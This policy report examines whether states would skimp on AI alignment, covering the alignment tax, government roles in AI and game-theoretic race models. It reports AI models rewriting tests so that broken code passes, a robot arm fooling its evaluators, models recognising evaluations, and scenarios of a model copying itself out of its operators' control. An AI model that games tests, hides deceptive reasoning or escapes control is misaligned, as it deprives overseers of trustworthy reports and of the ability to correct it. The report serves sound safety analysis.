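# Would governments and militaries skimp on AI alignment?

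## What would it mean for a state to skimp on alignment?

AI alignment is the work of making an artificial intelligence system pursue the objectives its developers and operators intend. A system that ends up pursuing some other objective is misaligned. Alignment is necessary because engineers train modern AI rather than writing rules for it to follow. Training adjusts as many as trillions of numerical settings until the system's output scores well, and nobody can tell from those settings how the system will behave in a new situation. Governments matter here because they buy, fund and regulate AI, their armed forces and spy agencies run it on secret networks, and a government in a hurry may decide to postpone alignment work.

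In everyday programming, for example, someone may ask an AI model to fix software until it passes its automatic tests, and the model may rewrite the tests instead. The tests then pass, but the software is still broken. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model from the American company Anthropic, occasionally did this even when told not to, according to *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS).

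Suppose an air force trains a system to find missile launchers in aerial photographs, and nearly every launcher in the training pictures stands beside the same type of fuel truck. The system may learn to find fuel trucks instead of launchers. It will score well in tests that use similar pictures, and will continue to do well until an enemy parks the trucks away from the launchers.

Some writers use "alignment" more broadly, to include whether a system's objectives are good. The Pentagon's digital and AI office, for example, defines it in terms of human preferences and values. CNAS uses the narrow sense, which leaves aside whether the objectives are good. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which governs AI in American defence and intelligence, instead requires "assurance", meaning that agencies must ensure their systems are reliable, robust, steerable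 and controllable. It defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues a given set of objectives, which is very nearly alignment in the narrow sense. Controllability is the ability to monitor a system and correct it.

Loss of control occurs when AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily correct or stop them. Misalignment alone is not enough. If operators notice that a system is misaligned and can switch it off, their project has failed but they still have control.

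### Misaligned, unreliable or misused

Armed forces have long dealt with machines that fail. In 1991 a software timing error in an American Patriot missile battery let an Iraqi Scud through, killing 28 soldiers at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia. In 2003 Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three. CNAS treats these accidents as simple unreliability. Such accidents drove decades of spending on testing, which works fairly well for conventional software because engineers can trace the rules the program follows.

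Greater ability makes an unreliable system better, but it may make a misaligned one worse, because the added ability serves the wrong objective. If an air force's system for finding launchers has learned to look for fuel trucks instead, sharper cameras and a larger model will make it better at finding fuel trucks.

Misalignment can also stay hidden in testing. CNAS describes two experiments. In one, an example of specification gaming, or reward hacking, human evaluators watched a robot arm through a camera and rewarded it for grasping an object. The arm learned to place itself between the camera and the object, which looked the same to them. In the other, an example of goal misgeneralisation, a software agent learned to run obstacle courses on which a coin always lay at the right-hand end. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the right-hand edge. The reward had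 been correct, but going right had always led to the coin in training, so no test on the original courses could have shown which of the two the agent had learned to pursue.

Some newer models can detect when they are being tested, which complicates evaluation. On certain alignment tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated that it might be under evaluation more than 80 percent of the time, compared with less than 10 percent for its predecessor. When Anthropic suppressed the internal features associated with that awareness, misaligned behaviour became more common. A military tester who sees a clean result therefore has to consider whether the model would behave the same way outside the test.

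Unreliable and misaligned programs also differ in how their errors add up. An unreliable logistics program errs in all directions, and staff can correct its mistakes one at a time, whereas a misaligned program's mistakes all push the same way. CNAS thinks a misaligned program is also more likely to work against attempts to correct it. That claim rests largely on experiments in contrived settings, and CNAS concedes that, up to early 2026, misalignment had been more severe in the laboratory than in real use.

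Misuse differs from misalignment because the fault lies with the people giving the orders. A system that accurately tracks dissidents for a secret police force on command is aligned in the narrow sense. Much of the public dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in 2026 was about how AI could be used. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the company wanted contract terms against mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous lethal weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on "all lawful purposes". CNAS traces part of the dispute to differing views about reliability and alignment, so it was not purely about use. Sabotage can also be hard to distinguish from misalignment. An enemy who plants a hidden trigger in a model produces behaviour much like misalignment, and many of the same tools detect both, but misalignment can arise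 in ordinary training without an enemy.

### The alignment tax

Care costs something. The alignment tax is the extra time, money, computing power or lost performance that an aligned system costs compared with an unaligned one. Its main parts are:

- safety training, which uses staff and computing time that could have gone into making the system more capable;
- testing, including exercises in which a team tries to make the system do harm;
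- delay, while rivals or enemies may be fielding systems of their own;
- restricted access, meaning the data, networks and powers that operators withhold until they trust the system;
- lost performance, where the safer version refuses or fumbles tasks that the other would complete.

Restricted access can be the heaviest of these burdens. One American official told Vincent that they could get as much done in 20 minutes with a commercial model at home as in four hours on government systems, where staff could not build AI agents or connect the model to their email. Those limits may have more to do with network security than with misalignment, but restricting access for the sake of alignment would cause the same kind of loss. CNAS expects the pressure to lift such restrictions to grow as models improve, because connecting a model to command systems is much more useful when the model plans well.

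Alignment work offsets part of the alignment tax, because commanders will not hand important work to a system they distrust. CNAS argues that trust used to matter less than raw ability but will become the main limit on military AI. On that view, a state that cut alignment work to get ahead would end up with systems it dared not use. The argument is weaker when misalignment is hidden, because commanders may then trust a system they shouldn't.

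In a hypothetical case of skimping, a defence ministry wants a planning assistant built on a commercial model. Its officials draw up a twelve-month plan and then, under pressure, a nine-month one.

| Step | Full plan (months) | Shortened plan (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Adapting the model and connecting it to ministry systems | 5 | 5 |
| Safety training | 2 | 1.5 |
| Ordinary performance tests | 1.5 | 1.5 |
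| Exercise in which a team plays a misaligned model and looks for ways to do harm | 1.5 | 0 |
| Trial with restricted access | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 12 | 9 |

Suppose that having the assistant three months early is worth $70 million, that a serious failure would cost $10 billion, and that the cuts raise the chance of one from 1 percent to 3 percent. The added expected loss is 2 percent of $10 billion, or $200 million, which is more than the ministry gains from having the assistant early. If the cuts had raised the chance only to 1.5 percent, the added expected loss would have been $50 million, and the shorter plan would have been sensible. Skimping means doing less alignment work than the risk warrants, knowingly or carelessly, so counting skipped steps isn't enough to show that a state has skimped.

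This bad trade is easy to make for two reasons. First, the ministry does not know the percentages, and the exercise it cancelled was one of the few ways to learn them. Second, the loss may fall mostly on others. If officials count only a quarter of the $10 billion as their own loss, the $200 million becomes $50 million in their calculation, and the shorter plan looks prudent.

### When care decides the outcome

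How much it matters whether a state skimps on alignment depends on how hard alignment is. If ordinary commercial training is enough to produce systems that do what their operators intend, a careless government loses little. If no method works, a careful developer's system is as dangerous as a careless one's, and the only useful precaution is not to build it. State conduct matters most between these extremes, where alignment is achievable for developers who put in the effort and accept the sacrifices it requires.

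When a disaster would spread beyond the programme that caused it, one careless programme can outweigh the precautions of all the others. Suppose ten programmes each have an independent 1 percent chance of causing such a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or just under 10 percent. If one programme cuts corners and its own risk rises to 20 percent, the total becomes 1 − (0.99⁹ × 0.8), or about 27 percent. If the other nine then halve their risk, the total falls only to about 24 percent. Bringing the careless programme back to a 1 percent risk would return the total to just under 10 percent, even if the other nine changed nothing.

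The figures are made up, and the calculation depends on the assumption that harm spreads. CNAS gives two ways it could. A model with strong hacking skills might copy itself to outside computers, and its operators would then lose most of their ability to change it or shut it down. Or a misaligned model might pass its misalignment on to successors it helps build, by writing their training data and grading their behaviour. CNAS expects national security agencies to face the copying problem early, because they are the most likely to run models with the best offensive hacking skills.

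However, a careless programme may also lag behind others, with a system too weak to escape human control, and careful programmes may be able to contain systems that careless ones release. A careless programme is therefore mainly a worry if its AI is among the most advanced.

### The parts a state can play

A state can skimp on alignment without training a model itself. It can do so in any of five roles, and a large state holds several of them at once.

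| Role | What the state does | What skimping looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Trains its own models in a national laboratory or a military programme | Managers shorten safety training or overrule their testers to meet a date |
| Adapter | Takes a commercial or open model and trains it further for its own purposes | The agency relies on the original developer's tests, although further training may have changed the model |
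| Customer | Buys access to models that companies run or install | Contracts reward speed and ability and ask for no evidence of alignment, or commanders give a new system wide powers at once |
| Funder | Pays for research and computing, or buys stakes in companies | Money goes to capability while alignment problems that companies neglect go without |
| Regulator | Sets the terms on which developers may train and release models | Officials take developers' word for safety, or exempt the state's own projects |

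Skimping is easiest to recognise when a developer cancels a test, but a government buying AI can also do harm, even with good intentions. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and that reasoning sometimes reveals a plan to deceive. CNAS warns that if government buyers mark models down for such passages, developers will have a reason to train models not to write them, without removing the deception. The models would then be harder to check.

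### Who trains frontier models

Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, come mainly from companies. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, draws on the research group Epoch AI's database, which lists 95 notable models for 2025. Industry produced 87 of them, companies and universities together produced five, a university alone produced one, and two are classed as "other". The database has no category for governments. OpenAI had 19 models on the list, Google 12 and the Chinese company Alibaba 11. By country, the United States had 50 and China 30. The list is a rough guide to the frontier because Epoch picks the models by hand, partly for their historical interest. It also would not include a secret government model.

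American behaviour in 2026 suggests that no such model exists in the United States, or at least none that the armed forces can use. In the June memorandum, the White House ordered agencies to buy faster to close the gap between the AI available to the public and the AI available to national security staff. A government with a better secret model would have less reason to worry about that gap. *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 1 May the Department of War (the Department of Defense's name since late 2025) signed agreements with seven companies to put their models on its classified networks. By September the department was offering special versions of ChatGPT and Grok to 3 million military and civilian staff, according to *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Emil Michael, the Pentagon's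 head of research and engineering, told reporters that the leading company changed every month, maybe every week, so his department needed several suppliers.

The Pentagon, then, is mostly a customer. The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk* reports that daily users of GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general-purpose platform, rose from 80,000 at its launch in December 2025 to 1.5 million in June 2026. This growth came under a January 2026 strategy that ranks slowness as a greater danger than imperfect alignment.

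### What states do themselves

The American armed forces are also moving towards adapting companies' models. By early 2026 these models already ran inside classified systems, where they could read secret documents but did not learn from them. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* describes a plan to train military versions on such material. It summarises an MIT Technology Review report that cited an American defence official. Technicians would train a copy of a company's model on classified data in an accredited data centre. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only rarely and with security clearance. Trials on unclassified material, such as commercial satellite pictures, would come first.

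Further training can change a model's alignment. Companies have mostly trained their models to be helpful, honest and harmless. Military work requires withholding information from people without clearance, deceiving an enemy and using force, but only under proper authority, which CNAS judges meaningfully harder to teach. CNAS also cites Anthropic research in which standard safety training produced models that behaved well on prompts like those in the training but stayed misaligned on other tasks. Tests on the civilian version of a model are therefore limited evidence that the military version is aligned. The tests have to be repeated on the military version, and because secret data is involved, only the state can decide who runs them.

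The closest thing the United States has to a state AI project is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump created by executive order on 24 November 2025. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), compares the mission's urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. It puts the Department of Energy in charge of a computing platform where scientists are meant to train "scientific foundation models" on federal data and build AI agents that test hypotheses and automate research. The aim is to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade. In June 2026 the White House added national security work to the mission.

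Unlike the Manhattan Project, which made its own product, Genesis relies on companies. The Department of Energy announced over $320 million in early awards (*Energy Department Advances Investments in AI for Science*) and later a $293 million funding round. In October 2026 eleven companies pledged $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits, including $1 billion from the chip designer Nvidia (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis*). That is more than seven times either federal sum, though credits are not cash. Companies also outnumbered universities and national laboratories among the teams that won the first 278 awards. By October the portfolio had reached 297 projects (Department of Energy, 2026, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*). Darío Gil, who runs the mission, has had to rebut reports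 that his office was diverting other research money into it (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

The Department of Energy is developing even the mission's own model with a company, a small American firm called Arcee. The department announced the model, Genesis-Science-1, in August 2026 (Department of Energy, 2026). It is for scientific research, and anyone will be able to download its weights, the numerical settings it learns in training. Universities, laboratories and companies can apply to supply scientific texts, practice tasks and tests, and the department has asked for scientists to review the model's behaviour (Department of Energy, 2026). The state is therefore co-developing a specialised model, not a general-purpose frontier model.

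The founding order has detailed provisions on cybersecurity, secrecy and the vetting of users. It requires a yearly report on the platform's status, users, scientific results and partnerships, but it does not require anyone to test whether the models and agents pursue the objectives their operators intend. This is weak evidence of skimping, because a model that predicts the properties of alloys poses little danger of loss of control, and the assurance rules of June 2026 cover whatever the defence and intelligence agencies adopt. But the order also provides for AI-directed experiments in robotic laboratories, where an agent with a wrong objective could do physical damage.

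Elsewhere, some states have laboratories that train large models. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence both have government backing and have released models. So has the Technology Innovation Institute, which belongs to the government of Abu Dhabi. In 2025, Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology and its national supercomputing centre released an open model called Apertus. None of these bodies is on Stanford HAI's list of the twenty organisations with the largest number of notable models in 2025, though Tsinghua University, a public university in Beijing, is on it with four.

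China's government has more influence as a funder. The AI Index estimates that guidance funds, through which Chinese authorities invest in favoured industries, have put $184 billion into the country's AI firms since 2000. Quartz points out that the usual comparison of private investment ($285.9 billion in the United States, $12.4 billion in China) leaves this money out. The firms that receive it still do most of the training, and the Chinese army, like the American one, buys much of its AI from outside suppliers.

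## Why might rivalry between states lead them to accept less safety?

A state that would develop AI carefully if it had no rival may be less careful when it has one. Its rival can move ahead while it spends time on alignment, and a government may fear its rival's victory almost as much as an accident. Some people conclude that states have no choice but to race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank that opposed a proposed ban on superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human ability at nearly all economically useful work). The institute pointed out that the head of the Chinese company Alibaba had announced a plan to build superintelligence, with over $53 billion of investment. It argued that a ban that only the United States observed would give China an enormous advantage.

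Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show when this argument holds. Its results are predictions about simplified rivals, not evidence of how real governments behave.

### A race between two states

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. A lot of later work builds on this model. With two states as the teams, the rules are as follows.

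- Each state has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety).
- Its score is c − s, and the state with the higher score builds the AI first.
- The winner's AI is safe with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The loser's safety level makes no difference.
- A state receives 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if its rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster.

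Enmity, e, is how much worse a state finds its rival's safe victory than its own. At e = 0 a state does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it finds the rival's victory as bad as a disaster. Capability and safety are on the same scale, so a state that is 0.2 behind in capability can overtake only by accepting 20 percentage points more risk than the leader.

Suppose both states know the size of the lead, Δ, and the leader chooses safety s. The follower can let the leader win, which is worth s(1 − e) to it on average. Or it can overtake by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ, which is worth almost s − Δ. It will stay behind as long as

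s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader chooses the highest level of safety that keeps it in first place, which is min(1, Δ/e). This matches the formula in the 2013 paper, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) restates. The formula assumes that the follower never sets its safety so low that it would regret winning. If the follower were willing to do that, it could push the leader's safety even lower.

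With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.2, the leader can choose full safety and still win. At an enmity of 0.5, its safety falls to 0.4, which means a 60 percent risk of disaster. At an enmity of 1, its safety falls to 0.2, which means an 80 percent risk. The leader would like to be safer, but if it were, it would lose to a rival with an even more dangerous system. An agreement that bound both states to full safety would leave neither worse off. At an enmity of 0.5, it would raise the leader's expected payoff from 0.4 to 1 and the follower's from 0.2 to 0.5.

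The risk also falls if the states reduce the stakes. Bova and colleagues studied a pledge by AI companies to give away part of any enormous profits. If the winner gives half the prize to causes that both sides value as highly as their own success, the effect is the same as halving their enmity. With a lead of 0.2 and an initial enmity of 1, this lowers the risk from 80 to 60 percent. Between states, the equivalent would be a treaty to share the benefits of AI. The loser would have to trust the winner to honour it, since the winner might by then be too powerful for anyone to force it to comply.

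### When disaster is worse than defeat

At an enmity of 1, the model treats a rival's victory as no better than a disaster. Many governments would surely disagree, since a country can recover from defeat but may not survive a loss of control over very powerful AI. This report therefore extends Armstrong and colleagues' model by giving disaster a payoff of −D instead of 0.

If the leader wins with safety s, the follower now expects s(1 − e) − (1 − s)D. If the follower overtakes with safety just below s − Δ, it expects almost (s − Δ) − (1 − s + Δ)D. It prefers to stay behind when

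s ≤ Δ(1 + D)/e.

The leader's safety is therefore min(1, Δ(1 + D)/e). This holds when neither state would prefer a disaster to losing (e ≤ 1 + D). The table gives the risk of disaster when the lead is 0.2.

| Cost of disaster (D) | Enmity 0.2 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 60% | 80% |
| 1 | 0% | 20% | 60% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| 4 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In the right-hand column, the leader's safety rises from 0.2 at D = 0 to 1 at D = 4, so fear of disaster can cancel out even extreme rivalry. The result is the same as if enmity had fallen to e/(1 + D), because both states care less about who wins when disaster would be so much worse than a safe result.

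The D in the formula is the follower's, whose reluctance to gamble allows the leader to be careful. A leader that fears disaster still ends up with a safety of 0.2 if the follower doesn't fear it, or if the follower hides its fear and the leader assumes it has none. Since either state may turn out to be the follower, fear of disaster reliably protects them only if both have it and each knows that the other does.

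Roussel and colleagues reach a similar result with a different model. Each of two states either pauses, which is completely safe, or races, which carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. The harm from a catastrophe can be greater than the value of winning. Both states race if they think this harm would be low, especially when they are nearly level, and both pause if they think it would be extremely high. Between these extremes, each state may be willing to pause only if the other does, so the outcome depends on trust. It is also possible that the leader pauses while the follower, which sees a small chance of overtaking, keeps racing.

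A pause is easier to sustain when the winner's advantage is smaller, or when states are less sure that superintelligence can be built. Roussel and colleagues think the conditions for a pause are still limited, though improving. Their 15 percent figure is a rough estimate based on surveys of AI researchers. Two of the seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which published the proposed ban.

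### Disaster as a shared hazard

In the 2013 model, disaster can happen only when the winner finishes. Several 2026 models instead assume a continuing risk of disaster for every competitor for as long as AI development outpaces safety.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower development so that safety research could catch up, and the heads of other American AI companies soon agreed. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, asked when two competing firms would slow down without a government forcing them to. They think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

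Each firm in the model can develop AI at any speed from zero to a maximum, and can change speed at any time. Safety research advances steadily, but more slowly than a firm at full speed. Once the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. Each firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's.

In the simplest version, with a constant hazard, both firms do better by keeping pace with safety research if

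hazard from racing > (1 − g) × profit growth from racing,

where g is the speed of safety research as a fraction of racing speed. Suppose that racing would raise both firms' profits by 10 percent a year and that g is one half. Slowing down costs each firm 5 percentage points of growth, so both gain by it if racing carries more than a 5 percent annual risk of disaster. But each firm also gains by getting ahead of the other, so they may race even when both would prefer not to.

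Fudenberg and Koh find that only racing is stable when the danger is low, and only restraint is stable when it is high. In between, both are stable, and each firm does what it expects its rival to do, so a widespread belief that a race is inevitable could be enough to cause one. Restraint can last without a treaty because a competitor that sees its rival speed up can respond.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the opposite conclusion about fear. Tan considers a race already under way, in which the winner takes nearly everything and a disaster ruins both sides. Each competitor must decide whether to deploy its AI now or wait and let the other go first. If the rival's AI would be just as dangerous, waiting does not make disaster less likely. In the notation used above, with p as the chance of disaster, going first is worth (1 − p) − pD, and waiting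 is worth (1 − p)(1 − e) − pD. The difference, e(1 − p), does not depend on D, so going first looks better however terrible the disaster would be. Tan also expects that smaller disasters would not slow the race, because they would leave the prize intact.

The two conclusions differ because the models make different assumptions about who adds to the danger. In the race model, the follower can overtake only by being less safe than the leader, so a higher D discourages overtaking. In Tan's model, the danger is the same whoever goes first, so D doesn't affect the decision. A government that is certain its rival will deploy a dangerous system anyway is in the situation Tan describes. If it also believes that its own system would be safer than its rival's, as both governments could at once, a higher D becomes a reason to hurry.

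Tan's remedies are to share the prize and to make whoever deploys an unsafe system pay for the damage. Liability would be hard to apply to states, because no court could force a great power to pay.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much a common limit on research might reduce the risk from racing. The model follows three AI companies from when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. If the companies race, this takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. Under the common limit, it takes 69 months and the risk falls to about 4 percent.

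These numbers are illustrative, and Gan took the main inputs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The comparison between kinds of restraint is more useful than the numbers themselves. If one company slows down alone, its rivals slow down only partly, and the risk falls much less than under a rule that binds everyone. In the model, the White House Accord of September 2026 does not slow the race, because it provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed.

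Gan also separates two reasons companies race. They want to win, and each bears only part of the danger it creates. The desire to win accounts for about 65 percent of the extra risk on average, or 44 percent if the starting risk is 25 percent instead of 75. If something similar is true of states, making them more aware of the danger would leave much of the problem unsolved.

Restraint by a single state may even backfire. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models an agreement between the United States and China, finds that rules slowing only the leading country reduce its chance of causing a catastrophe but can raise the worldwide chance of one if the follower keeps racing. Both countries gain if both hold back. Such agreements are harder to sustain between countries of similar capability, though cheaper monitoring and faster responses to cheating make them last longer.

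Having more competitors also tends to reduce safety. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) assume that an industry has a fixed stock of resources to divide between speed and safety. When they split that stock among more firms, more of it goes to speed. If the market is large enough, firms race even though they expect reaching the goal to do them more harm than good.

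### How people behave in a race

Few experiments have tested whether people act as these models predict. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, each player chose Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. Each game lasted at least five rounds, and after that every round had a 20 percent chance of being the last.

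The player who had gone furthest won a prize worth £2, while a single round paid only a few pence. But the winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

The main analysis covers 2,888 choices by 338 people in 172 pairs. Before the experiment, the researchers predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and that a person's general appetite for risk would predict their choices. Neither prediction held. Players chose Unsafe about 56 percent of the time at both higher risk levels and 64 percent at the lowest.

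The effect in the paper's title comes from an after-the-fact exploratory analysis. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 34 percent (0.296 in log-odds, p = 0.048), which would turn a 50 percent chance into 57 percent. The finding is fragile, since it is no longer statistically significant if the analysis leaves out how each player began the game (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates point the other way, with players who were ahead more likely to choose Unsafe again.

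The rival's last move predicted unsafe choices better than falling behind did. When a player had just chosen Safe, seeing the rival choose Unsafe raised the player's odds of choosing Unsafe next by about 84 percent (0.607 in log-odds, p = 0.002). The experiment is therefore better evidence that recklessness spreads between rivals than that falling behind causes it. Neither result transfers easily to governments, because the players were individuals with only a few pounds at stake. A setback in the game also hurt only the winner, whereas a loss of control over AI could hurt both sides.

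### Do the assumptions fit real states?

The race model assumes a heavy alignment tax, in which each unit of safety lowers a state's score by a full unit. If a unit of safety lowers the score by only k units, the follower must give up Δ/k of safety to overtake, and the same reasoning as before gives the leader a safety of min(1, Δ/(ke)). With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, halving the tax doubles the leader's safety to 0.4, and cutting it to a fifth allows full safety. Research that lowers the alignment tax can therefore reduce skimping even if the states trust each other no more than before.

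Some safety work may bring a competitive advantage that justifies the effort. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that as AI does more of the work, people's capacity to check it becomes scarce, so companies that are good at checking will have an advantage. CNAS similarly argues that trust will become the main limit on military AI. However, Catalini and colleagues also expect companies to profit from deploying systems they have not checked, because the company keeps the gains while others bear much of the risk. A defence ministry could be tempted to deploy unchecked systems for the same reason.

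The model also assumes a single finish line. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race in which developers earn something in every round and the winner receives a large prize at the end. If the end is far off, the regular earnings matter more than the prize, and careful developers do better. If the end is near, speed matters more. When reckless developers move 1.5 times as fast as careful ones, caution prevails only if the risk of disaster from recklessness is above 78 percent. Between 33 and 78 percent, everyone would be better off if all were careful, but recklessness spreads anyway.

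Most military AI resembles the long race, because a better logistics program or target-recognition system gives an army an advantage only until its rival catches up. A single finish line is more plausible for superintelligence, if the first state to build it could stop others from doing the same. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that the United States could lose such a race, that the race could provoke a conflict that might turn nuclear, or that AI itself could win. The 2013 model leaves out war and the possibility that a state sabotages its rival's data centres.

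Rival governments act on how close they believe superintelligence is, and they may be wrong. Officials who think it is two years away have a reason to skimp on alignment now, even if it is actually twenty years away.

The third assumption is that the states can see each other's progress. Armstrong and colleagues also analyzed the case where the states can't, and found that knowledge tends to make the race more dangerous. The table applies their formulas to two states whose capabilities could each fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

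| What each state knows | Risk at enmity 0.5 | Risk at enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither state's capability | 0% | 50% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 67% |
| Both states' capabilities | 42% | 67% |

States that do not know where they stand in the race choose a moderate level of safety. When they know they are almost level, they cut safety sharply to stay ahead. Knowing the rival's position as well as their own can help when the states are not very hostile to each other, because a state with a comfortable lead can then be careful without losing it.

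Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, find that information can also make a race safer. In their model, two firms keep developing until each decides to stop for good. If each sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond a certain point, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will see it and stop too. Both may race until disaster is certain if they detect each other's stopping slowly enough, or if each has too little confidence that its rival is rational. Faster detection does not always help, because when this confidence is moderate, it can tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

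The results differ partly because they concern different kinds of information. In the 2013 model, the states learn about each other's capabilities but choose only once, so they cannot respond to each other's choices. In *Racing to Ruin*, the firms learn what their rival has done and can respond. A spy's report that the rival is only weeks behind might therefore make a race more dangerous, while a reliable way to check that the rival has slowed down might make it safer. In practice, the same inspection could reveal both how capable a rival is and whether it has slowed down.

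Real governments have only partial knowledge of each other's progress, and misjudging it can raise the risk of disaster. Suppose the leader is 0.4 ahead but believes it is only 0.2 ahead. At an enmity of 0.5, it will choose a safety of 0.4 instead of 0.8, which triples the risk of disaster from 20 to 60 percent. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, secrecy also makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm that can hide its latest systems can build up a larger lead before its rival notices that it is cheating.

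### Is there an AI arms race?

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Paul Scharre of CNAS argues that there is no AI arms race, but that believing in one is dangerous. He uses the political scientist Michael Wallace's 1979 definition of an arms race as an abnormally fast rise in the military spending of two or more countries, caused by competition between them. Military spending normally grows 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, but in an arms race its growth exceeds 10 percent and may reach 25.

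By one estimate, the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in 2020, about 0.7 percent of its budget, which was far too little to count as an arms race. Scharre adds that AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity, rather than a weapon, and that countries may benefit more from its civilian uses than its military ones.

Rivalry between states can create a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make another feel less safe. The second state responds, and both may end up worse off. If armed forces believe they must field AI before their rivals do, they may cut testing short, whether or not those rivals are close to fielding it.

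Scharre cites the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like an aeroplane, as an example of haste. Under pressure to meet its schedule, the programme carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow effect called vortex ring state. In April 2000 that effect caused a crash that killed 19 service members. The case shows that a deadline can lead a military programme to cut testing, although the programme manager blamed a funding deadline rather than a foreign rival.

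A slow bureaucracy offers little protection against inadequate testing. The F-35 fighter took 25 years to get from conception to its first operational deployment, yet the Pentagon put it into production before its first test flight. But Scharre points out that armed forces have a strong reason to test their weapons, because they want to be able to trust and control them.

The claim that there is no arms race is harder to assess in 2026 than it was in 2021. Wallace's definition concerns total military spending, so even a very fast rise in AI budgets would not meet it on its own. Most of the money in AI is still private, and Scharre argued that private spending should not count towards an arms race because little of it goes into weapons. That argument is weaker now that the Pentagon runs private companies' general-purpose models on its classified networks, because money spent on improving a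 commercial chatbot may also improve a military planning tool.

Scharre's warning about beliefs has held up better. He advised states not to talk of an AI arms race, because such talk gives rivals a reason to take shortcuts. Since then, the White House has compared the urgency of the Genesis Mission to that of the Manhattan Project, and the Pentagon, in its January 2026 strategy, treats moving too slowly as a greater danger than imperfect alignment. A Chinese official who read these documents could reasonably conclude that the United States is racing.

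But orders to hurry do not prove that anyone has skipped a test, and the June 2026 White House memorandum that told agencies to buy AI faster also required assurance. In the V-22 case, government auditors found evidence of skimping by comparing the tests planned with the tests carried out. The same comparison for military AI systems would show whether belief in a race has led to cuts in testing.

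## Would a government or military project be more careful than a company?

Race models treat a state as one player that picks one level of safety. In a real government programme, ministers, officers, engineers and contractors all shape that choice, and each has a budget or a career to protect. People in a private laboratory work under different pressures, so the same race could lead governments and companies to different levels of care.

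### Money, time and staff

Companies have good reasons to underspend on alignment. CNAS describes the leading laboratories as competing fiercely for market share, and says hundreds of billions of dollars in company value depend on visible measures of whose model is best. A manager who moves scarce researchers and computing power to alignment gives up improvements customers would see now to guard against a problem that may not appear for years.

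Companies also face severe time pressure. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) points out that a frontier model loses its value within months, when a newer one appears. A three-month delay for testing could use up much of the time a company has to earn back its training costs. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), companies also have less reason to prevent harm that falls on outsiders, comes late or is hard to trace.

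A state project would not depend on sales, so its managers could spend a year on alignment without losing customers, and a treasury can usually cover losses for longer than investors will. But legislatures set budgets every year, and a programme that misses its deadlines may lose its funding to another. The Osprey's manager blamed a funding deadline of this kind for the missing tests. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) predicts that projects building human-level AI will face both military and business pressure to move quickly, and a state project that relied on contractors could easily face both.

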